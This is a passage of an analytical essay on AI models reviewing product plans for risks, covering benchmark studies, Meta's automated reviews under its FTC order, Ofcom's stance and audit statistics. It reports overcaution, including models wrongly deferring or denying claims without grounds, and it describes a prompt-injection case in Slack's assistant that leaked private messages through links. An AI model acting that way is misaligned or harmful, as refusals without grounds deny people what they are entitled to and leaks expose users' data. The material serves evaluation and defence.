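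Chen and colleagues tested harsher manipulation. They added invented legal authorities, irrelevant expert opinions and direct instructions to reach a certain verdict, and 56% of these attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded. Prompting the model to reason step by step or giving it worked examples lowered the success rate only to about 54%. Half of the attacks still succeeded against the researchers' own system, in which one agent argues for the prosecution, another argues for the defence, and a logic program checks which statutes apply. An ordinary product manager wouldn't write most of these attacks, so the figures are better evidence about deliberate manipulation than about optimism.

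*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) has a design that would suit product plans well. Eight models reviewed a fictional manufacturer's documents, each of which contained an ambiguous sign of a safety or compliance problem. The conditions differed only in one paragraph of the instructions, which covered how to make decisions. For product plans, a researcher could vary a paragraph on how much revenue a launch should bring in.

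If the pressure comes after the first verdict, the experiment also needs a neutral follow-up. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) includes one. Some models receive a message from a partner, a colleague or the client's finance chief disputing their estimate, while others are only asked to confirm or revise it. Without that comparison, it would be unclear whether a model gave in to the pressure or just reconsidered its answer, as it is for the complaint in the EU AI Act challenge.

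One proposed remedy is to hide from the model who is asking. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same dispute from each party's side and checks whether the model favours whichever party is the user. The model can then put the question to a fresh copy of itself without the biasing information, and the title indicates that this reduced the bias. In a product review, someone could give the model a neutral list of facts without the sales case or the launch date, but this would not supply any facts the product manager had left out.

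### Removing a decisive fact

When a plan lacks a fact that the verdict depends on, a model can ask for it, assume it or decide without it. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning When Not to Decide*, using claims for unemployment benefits in Colorado. They wrote 250 questions with the help of the state's staff training materials. In 56% of the questions, they withheld one to four facts needed for a decision, so the right answer was "inconclusive". In one case, an employer had fired someone for using drugs at work, and the law set five conditions for refusing benefits. The models decided correctly when the case covered all five conditions, but they still decided when it covered only four.

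The table shows the share of correct answers, first with an ordinary prompt and then with detailed instructions, including one to answer "inconclusive" when a critical fact was missing.

| Model | Complete cases, ordinary prompt | Incomplete cases, ordinary prompt | Complete cases, detailed instructions | Incomplete cases, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
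| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |

The ordinary prompt asked for a "clear determination", which may have discouraged the models from deferring. But the instructions didn't fully solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still decided most of the incomplete cases, and GPT-5.2 became so cautious that it got almost a third of the complete cases wrong.

Small gaps were the hardest for the models to notice. When four facts were missing, GPT-5.2 deferred in 70% of cases even with the ordinary prompt. When one was missing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 deferred in only 7%. The running app's missing retention period is a small gap of this kind.

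Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete claims, although none contained a disqualifying fact. In a product review, this would be like blocking a plan without grounds. Other models wrongly refused and approved claims in different proportions, so these results can't show whether a model would tend to clear or block an incomplete plan.

Models also fill in missing facts without saying so. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites a test on general prompts in which models assumed a value for an omitted fact and carried on in 41.1% of cases. Afane and colleagues cite work on logic and maths problems in which models picked the right clarifying question only 40% to 50% of the time, even when they could solve the complete problem.

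The best-tested remedy is to check each case against a list of required facts. Afane and colleagues built a system in which one agent extracts from the official guidance every fact that a decision needs. Another agent marks whether the case includes each fact, and a third checks those marks and decides whether any gap matters. The system can rule on the claim only after these steps. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system was right on 89% of the complete cases and 89% of the incomplete ones. When a single agent did all three jobs, accuracy on the incomplete cases fell to 75%.

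The researchers created the gaps by deleting facts. Real gaps are often less clear, as when a plan says the company keeps data "as long as necessary". Colorado also has official guidance that lists the relevant facts. A company could write a similar list for its plans, covering the minimum age, who can see the data and how long the company keeps it. The list would help with stalking only if it included a question such as how a user can stop a particular person from seeing them.

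Requiring the model to answer set questions can also make reviews more repeatable, as the 21-item prompt did for all but one of the models that Bücheler and colleagues tested. *ContextLens* (2026) has the model answer only questions about individual rules, and ordinary code then combines the answers into a verdict on compliance with the GDPR or the AI Act.

### The gap between the plan and the product

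Even a perfect review of a plan covers only what the plan describes. Engineers may build the feature differently, or change it after the review. Users may be able to delete their runs, as the plan describes, while a copy stays on the mapping vendor's server because nobody connected the two systems. In a similar case, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the photo app Everalbum of deceiving users about keeping their photos and videos after they had deactivated their accounts.

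A product can also fail when every part matches the plan. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) describes a weakness that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in Slack's AI assistant. The assistant could read public channels and the user's private messages, and it could show links in its answers. A reviewer could approve each function, since the user was allowed to see everything involved. But text that someone else had written in a public channel could make the assistant put information from the user's private messages into a link. Slack fixed the problem and said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data without permission.

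Kota proposes testing the data flows in the finished system. A tester puts a harmless instruction in a public document and an invented secret in a private one, then asks the assistant a question that should retrieve both. The secret must not appear in any answer, link or action. To test a privacy setting, the tester creates the same data before and after switching the setting on, then follows both sets through exports, training data and deletion. The company repeats the tests whenever the model, the search system or the permissions change.

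Such tests will also miss some problems. In an October 2026 survey by VentureBeat, which published Kota's article, 42% of respondents who test AI before release said their tests had missed failures, and about half of those failures had reached customers. The survey covered all kinds of failures, not only privacy failures.

Some rules don't need a model's judgement, because code can enforce them. *GROUND* (2026) is a system in which models answer questions about a company's data while a fixed program checks each query for forbidden access and missing filters. Across four models and three runs each, there were no violations of these rules, while systems without the check broke the security rules in 15% to 35% of cases. This result is a little less impressive than it looks, because the program blocks exactly the violations that the researchers counted. But such a check is a good way to make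 sure that, for example, the running app never sends a runner's position to someone the runner has removed as a friend.

### When one model drafts and reviews the plan

Some errors come from how a company organises its reviews. Over many reviews, teams can learn which wording passes. *Prompting from the bench* warns about similar "prompt shopping" in legal interpretation.

A product manager can also weaken the review unintentionally by drafting the plan with the same model that later reviews it. If the model leaves data retention out of the draft, it may well miss the omission in review, so the review is less independent than it looks. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also cites evidence that AI judges prefer text they wrote themselves, which could make the model more lenient towards its own draft.

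Using a different model for the review is only a partial remedy, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Shared wrong answers were more common among models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and among more accurate models. In the test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, pairs of models from three companies agreed on 70% to 79% of the answers, while each model agreed with the court on only 46% to 54%.

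Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much this reduces the value of extra AI judges. Among ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

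The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a second AI review adds. Two different models with a correlation of 0.21 count as about 1.7 independent reviewers. The two GPT-5.4 runs that both missed the same 40 papers count as only about 1.2, because the correlation between their misses is about 0.68. These numbers are only a guide, since the tasks were different and neither involved a model reviewing its own draft, but they suggest that switching models helps considerably more than running the same one again.

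Using a different type of AI may not avoid the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built only to choose between set options, and found that both kinds tended to be wrong on the same cases. Its results don't show whether this comes from similar training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

*Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes sending a case to a person whenever AI judges disagree, instead of settling it by vote. This is sensible for close cases, and a company could also do it when repeated runs disagree. It doesn't help when every model overlooks the stalker, because they all agree. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes the models share. For product plans, specialists would have to assess some plans that every model had cleared, without reading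 the models' reviews first.

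## What companies report from AI reviews in use

Meta and Anthropic have both described how they use AI to review their own products. Meta reports how many reviews it does, and Anthropic reports how much time it saves, but neither account includes the share of risks that the AI misses.

### The order behind Meta's reviews

Meta has to review its products for privacy risks because of past disputes with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, accepted an FTC order about how it handled users' data. In 2019 the US government accused it of breaking that order, for example by misrepresenting how much control users had over their privacy. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and follow stricter rules, set out in the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020).

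Under these rules, Meta must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch, and record whether it approved the product, approved it with conditions or rejected it. Riskier products need a longer written report. These include completely new products, products for minors, and products that use health, financial or biometric information. The report must list any safeguards that Meta knew about but did not adopt, and explain why it did not adopt each one.

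The order doesn't require a person to do the review, so automating it doesn't by itself breach the order. The order also covers only privacy, so a payment feature that makes fraud easy could pass the review.

An independent assessor examines the privacy programme every two years, for 20 years. Meta picks the assessor, but the FTC must approve the choice. The assessor must look for gaps, explain why the evidence is sufficient, and not rely primarily on what Meta's managers assert. A committee of independent directors meets the assessor every quarter. Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must also certify every quarter that the programme complies. According to the FTC (2019), a false certification exposes them personally to civil and criminal penalties.

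Little of this is public. The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment, and MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes the published version. Protiviti found "meaningful progress" but also gaps that required substantial further work. Several paragraphs about which documents Protiviti examined are redacted, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the assessment was.

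In May 2023 the FTC cited those gaps when it accused Meta of breaking the 2020 order too (Appel, 2023). It proposed tighter terms, including a ban on selling information about minors for targeted ads. Meta took the agency to court, and an appeals court revived its challenge in May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). The dispute was still going on in April 2026, when the government asked a court to reject another attempt by Meta to stop the proceedings (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026).

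Protiviti and the FTC criticised Meta's programme when people did almost all the reviewing. They assessed the whole programme rather than counting missed risks, but their criticism is a reason not to treat Meta's earlier human reviews as a high standard.

### From specialists to an "instant decision"

In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* reported on internal documents showing that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, risk assessors had to approve a product update before it could reach users. In the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the risk areas and what the team must do about them. The team then verifies for itself that it has met these requirements. Specialists still review some projects, such as those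 with new risks, but no longer by default.

According to the documents, Meta was also considering automated reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and "integrity", which includes violent content and falsehoods. Decisions about products and data for users in the European Union would stay with the company's Irish headquarters.

Meta replied it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. It also said it was auditing the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed, but NPR's report gives no results from those audits. TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* (2025) quotes a Meta statement that the company had invested over $8 billion in its privacy programme.

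The reply doesn't explain how Meta knows that a decision is low-risk before anyone has reviewed the plan. According to NPR, this depends largely on the product team, which answers the questionnaire and can ask for a human review. If the team behind the invented running app doesn't think of stalking, it will probably describe the live map as a small update to an existing feature. The AI may then clear the map without a review by a specialist, who might have noticed the risk.

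Former employees made a similar objection. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't primarily judge them on privacy. He said some past self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Another former employee called faster reviews almost "self-defeating", because outsiders who scrutinize Meta's launches regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more positive. She said a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, but that people must check it.

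These people know how Meta works, but they were predicting the change's effects, and none of them reported measurements of the new system.

### What Meta has said since

In June 2025 Meta denied using AI to make decisions about risk (Figueiredo, 2025, *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern*). Rob Sherman, a privacy and AI policy executive at Meta, wrote that month that the company's tool flags the legal and policy requirements for a product and saves experts time.

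This is hard to reconcile with an "instant decision", although the disagreement may mostly be about what counts as a decision. If a tool lists the requirements and the team can launch once it has met them, leaving out a requirement has much the same effect on users as wrongly clearing the plan, whether or not Meta calls this a decision.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, its compliance chief for products, explained that technology could now handle routine processes, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). Meta didn't announce a number, but CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* cites insiders who told the New York Times that at least 100 people would leave or move to other jobs.

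Protti wrote in the memo that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* points out that the published parts of the memo mention a "consistent and automated process", not AI. Ordinary software could account for some of the improvement, and Meta had also hired many people in earlier years. The cuts show that Meta's managers were confident in the new process, which is weak evidence that it works.

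In Meta's fullest account, from March 2026, Protti writes that AI fills in forms, finds the requirements that apply, scans product proposals for problems and checks products against a library of policies and regulations. He also writes that it helps people notice things they might otherwise miss, but gives no example. The only figure he gives for the reviews is that Meta conducts tens of thousands a year, which is consistent with the average of 1,800 a month that the company has published elsewhere.

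According to Protti, in most cases AI makes the first pass and experts "double check" for accuracy. This sounds more cautious than the process NPR described, which Meta may have changed since. But Protti doesn't specify what the experts read. They can reject false alarms by checking the AI's findings, but they can find risks the AI missed only if they also read the plans. If they read only a sample of plans, most of the missed risks will go undetected.

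Protti argues that AI lets experts concentrate on the hardest cases. That benefit depends on how many experts remain. The Star's *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) reports that layoffs and transfers in a restructuring Meta began in May 2026 would affect about 20% of its workforce. This company-wide figure doesn't show how many risk reviewers were affected.

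Meta also checks what its products do with data after launch. Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues (2026) explain in *PrivacyLib* that manual privacy audits can go out of date as systems change. Meta's engineers describe software that can block forbidden uses of data when a system requests it. This software helps when a product departs from its approved plan, but it can't stop a harmful feature that the plan allowed.

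### Would AI repeat Meta's past approvals?

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji argue that AI is unsuitable for risk review because it reproduces patterns from its training. They say that it cannot identify new risks, and that an AI trained on Meta's past decisions would approve whatever Meta used to approve.

The first part of this argument is overstated, because even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found real risks in the Italian security test that were missing from finished analyses. The second part is more convincing. Past decisions also shape the calibration table in Anthropic's *launch-review*, and a lenient table can lead an AI to clear a risk it has identified.

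Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji describe an internal Meta policy that allowed the company's AI characters to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the policy. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also cite reports that employees had warned about such conversations and that Zuckerberg largely ignored the warnings.

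Because people had already noticed the risk, an AI reviewer that also detected it might not have changed anything. But an AI that learned from the approved policy could treat similar products as acceptable in every later review.

Critics have also asked whether Meta's formal risk assessment missed the danger. In September 2025 the Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a British charity that campaigns against online suicide and self-harm material, asked the UK regulator Ofcom to consider an investigation. It argued that an adequate assessment would have identified risks that Meta was by then rushing to address. Meta's assessment may well have missed those risks, but that is evidence about AI reviewers only if AI did the assessment, which the complaint doesn't establish.

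### What Ofcom requires

NPR's report had already prompted a complaint to the British regulator Ofcom. In June 2025, a group of charities and experts, including the children's charity NSPCC and a former Meta safety lead, sent Ofcom a letter about risk assessments (Molly Rose Foundation, *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act*, 2025). The Act requires these assessments to be "suitable and sufficient", and the group asked Ofcom to state publicly that an assessment produced wholly or mostly by automation would not normally meet this standard. They also suggested that Meta might have to assess the risks of changing its review process.

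The letter treats Meta's internal product reviews and the assessments that the Act requires as one process. NPR's documents were about the internal reviews, so the two sides may have been talking partly about different things.

Ofcom didn't adopt the proposed rule. Its officials said platforms could use AI to help with risk assessments as long as people remained accountable, according to MLex's *Platforms can use AI in risk assessments if humans are in charge*. Figueiredo adds that the staff who completed, reviewed and approved an assessment must sign it. Ofcom therefore judges the quality of the assessment and whether someone is accountable for it, rather than how the company produced it.

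This position is reasonable, but it relies on accountability that was often missing. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), citing Ofcom's analysis, reports that two thirds of assessments in the Act's first year did not name a person responsible for making sure they were robust. One major platform rated itself low-risk for every harm it had analysed. Of 69 assessments of illegal content, only one rated the risk of users encouraging or assisting suicide as high.

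Ofcom's *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (May 2026) reported "unacceptable issues" with many of the more than 100 assessments Ofcom had received. Many services changed their risk ratings after Ofcom objected. The criticisms don't show whether AI-written assessments are better or worse than those written by people, because they don't distinguish between the two. But companies should be careful about using old assessments to train or test an AI reviewer. An AI that agreed with these platforms about suicide would look reliable when tested against their assessments, yet miss the risk almost every time.

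Ofcom also told six large services that they must assess significant updates, such as new AI tools, before releasing them. Meta, Roblox, Snap and YouTube agreed to notify Ofcom when they complete these assessments, and TikTok agreed to do so where required. Ofcom can then ask to see an assessment, which gives it a chance before launch to spot risks the company missed, at least for the biggest changes.

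### How Anthropic's lawyers use their own tool

Lawyers who review products at Anthropic use the AI that the company sells. Mark Pike, who created its legal plugins, estimates in Legal Business' *'I absolutely rely on Claude'* that a privacy impact assessment used to take two to three hours and now takes 20 minutes, with human oversight. That is a time saving of 83% to 89%.

Pike's figure doesn't show which part of the work became faster. Copying facts from a product plan into a form takes time and finds few risks, so little is lost if AI does it. But a lawyer who fills in the form by hand also has to read the plan closely, and may notice that it gives no retention period. A lawyer who spends 20 minutes on a finished draft has less chance to notice what the draft leaves out. The figure also comes from the person who built the product, not from a timed comparison.

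Faster reviews also lead to more reviews. A team that cuts a PIA from 150 minutes to 20 can do 7.5 times as many in the same hours. If it does that many and misses risks at the same rate as before, it will miss 7.5 times as many risks. This could still be an improvement, because some of the additional plans would otherwise have had no review.

In his interview with Stanford Law School, Pike describes a second use that may be more important. Anthropic's legal team uses agents to read the company's code and find out what its engineers are building, often before the lawyers receive a product brief. Pike says researchers and other staff now build products too, and that the old launch process of six to eight weeks is gone. He had also just begun testing a dashboard that shows upcoming launches in near real time, instead of in a monthly or quarterly meeting.

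These agents address risks that are missed because nobody submitted a plan for review, which tests on finished plans can't measure. Reading the code can also reveal that engineers are storing data the plan doesn't mention. It is less helpful for identifying abuse by other users, because the code for a live map looks much the same whether the person watching is a friend or a violent former partner.

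Anthropic's lawyers still check everything that involves legal guidance before it ships, according to Pike. He doesn't report how often they find something the AI missed. The company could record this fairly easily, and it would be one of the most useful figures any company could publish about AI reviews.

### Speed, consistency and accuracy

Companies often present these three benefits together, but each needs its own evidence.

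| What the company reports | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Meta planned to automate its risk assessments (NPR) | Up to 90% | How much of the work is automated |
| Meta conducts many reviews (Protti) | Tens of thousands a year | Volume |
| Meta invested in its privacy programme (TechRepublic) | Over $8 billion | Spending |
| Anthropic's lawyers complete PIAs faster (Legal Business) | From two or three hours to 20 minutes | Speed |
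| Meta applies its standards more consistently (Protti) | None | Consistency |
| Meta's compliance outcomes are more accurate (Radical Compliance) | None | Accuracy |

The law students who checked debt cases with an AI assistant worked both faster and more accurately, but a company can't assume the same for a review that lacks a complete list of requirements.

An AI reviewer's consistency can make its errors worse. Suppose ten teams propose features with the same flaw, and each plan goes to a different specialist who has an 80% chance of noticing the flaw. On average, two of the ten plans get through, and the specialists who notice the flaw can warn the others. An AI reviewer that misses the flaw every time clears all ten plans, and nobody gets a warning. But once someone discovers a consistent error, the company can correct the AI's instructions and review all the old plans again, which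 would be far more work with ten specialists.

### What gets through when AI clears most plans

The figures in this example are invented. A company receives 10,000 product plans in a year, and 200 of them contain a serious problem. Its AI reviewer clears 9,000 plans without human review and escalates the other 1,000 to specialists, including 180 of the 200 with a serious problem.

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
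|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Cleared | 20 | 8,980 | 9,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The AI identifies 180 of the 200 serious plans, a recall of 0.90, and the other 20 go ahead without anyone having looked at them. This recall is much higher than the models' recall in PIA-Bench, although that test counted individual risks rather than plans.

The company could truthfully announce that 99.8% of the AI's clearances were correct. But serious problems are so rare that about 98% would have been correct even if the AI had picked the 9,000 plans at random.

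A claim about overall accuracy would be even more misleading. The AI correctly classified 180 serious and 8,980 harmless plans, so its accuracy is 91.6%, but a program that cleared every plan without reading it would be 98% accurate. A company that reports accuracy therefore also needs to report recall.

Specialists can also miss problems in the plans that reach them. More than four in five of the escalated plans are false alarms. If specialists get used to this and wrongly approve one in ten of the 180 serious plans, 18 go ahead in addition to the 20, for a total of 38.

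None of this shows that the company should go back to human review. If its specialists had to read all 10,000 plans in a hurry, they might catch only 150 of the serious ones and miss 50. A company can only tell whether the AI is an improvement if it also tests how many serious plans its human reviewers miss.

### Why a clean audit proves little

Meta says it audits automated decisions. The simplest way to do this is to draw a random sample of cleared plans and have specialists review them again. Suppose the company in the example checks 300 of its 9,000 cleared plans. The sample will contain an average of 0.67 serious plans, and the chance that it contains none is about half:

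chance of finding none = (1 − 20/9,000)^300 ≈ 0.51

So the audit is about as likely to come out clean as not, even though 20 serious plans got through. What a clean result can rule out follows from the same formula. If a share p of the cleared plans is serious, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take the value of p at which this chance falls to 5% as the upper limit. For small values of p, that gives a simple approximation known as the rule of three:

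upper limit ≈ 3 / n = 3 / 300 = 1%

One per cent of 9,000 plans is 90. After a clean audit of 300, the company can be reasonably confident that the AI missed no more than about 90 plans with serious risks, but it can't rule out a number close to that. If the AI missed 90 and caught 180, its recall would be only 0.67.

The company would need about 1,350 checks with no serious findings to bring the limit down to 20 plans. It could combine smaller audits over time to reach that number, but only while the model and the calibration table stay the same, because after a change to either, the earlier checks would have tested a different system.

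The rule also assumes that the auditors recognise every serious problem. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 180 plans. They could easily miss that many if they read the AI's memo first, or if they tend to miss the same kinds of problems as the AI.

A company can get much more out of the same 300 checks by focusing them on riskier plans. Suppose 900 of the cleared plans involve minors, location data or messages between strangers, and 15 of the 20 serious plans are among them. If the auditors draw all 300 plans from this group, the sample should include about five serious ones, with about a 0.2% chance of including none. The FTC's list of riskier products would be a sensible starting point for defining the group. The company should still check some other plans at random, because the remaining five serious ones are among the plans nobody expected to be risky.

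### Checks that measure misses directly

Random audits are inefficient because almost every plan they cover is harmless. A company can instead test the AI on plans it knows pose serious risks. For example, specialists could take an approved plan for the running app, which shows the weekly map only to the runner, and change it so that friends see the runner's live position and the runner can't block them. They would then submit the plan through the normal process, with no sign that it is a test.

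If the AI catches 90 of 100 plans with planted problems, its recall is probably between 0.83 and 0.94. This result is much more informative than a clean audit of 300 harmless plans. The company needs enough examples of each kind of risk, because by the rule of three, an AI that catches all 20 planted stalking cases could still miss up to about 15% of stalking cases in general. The study of chip code found that artificial errors can be easier to spot than real ones, so the measured recall may be too high. Also, specialists can only plant problems they have thought of.

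Parallel review avoids this limitation. The AI and a specialist assess the same plans independently, so the company can measure what the specialist missed as well as what the AI missed. In the example, a random sample of 500 of the 10,000 plans would contain only about ten serious ones, so most of the sample should come from the riskier categories.

Parallel review takes the least extra work before the AI has any power to clear plans. While specialists still read every plan, a company can run the AI in the background for a year and compare the results. In the example, it would collect up to 200 serious plans, and the specialists would spend little extra time except to settle disagreements. The same comparison becomes expensive once the company has stopped reviewing most plans by hand or has let the reviewers go.

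The third check is to replay past incidents by giving the AI the original pre-launch plan for a product that later caused harm, along with the calibration table from that time. Complaints and near misses that never became public are the best material because they aren't in the AI's training data. The company should include plans for similar products that caused no trouble, or an AI that flags everything will get a perfect score. A replay can also show why the original review failed. If the AI identifies the risk but the risk required no action under the old table, the company has to change the table, and a better model wouldn't help. Replays cover only harms that somebody noticed and reported.

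Meta's independent assessor is well placed to demand such tests, at least for privacy. The assessor receives a list of all Meta's privacy decisions every quarter and could choose plans for the tests from it. When Meta changes a safeguard during an assessment period, the order requires the assessor to evaluate the new version separately for the time it was in use. Replacing a human review with an AI one would seem to count as such a change. If the assessments have kept to the order's timetable, the current two-year period began around April 2025, as Meta was introducing the new process, and the assessor's report is due in mid-2027. The report goes to the FTC, and the public may again get only a redacted version.
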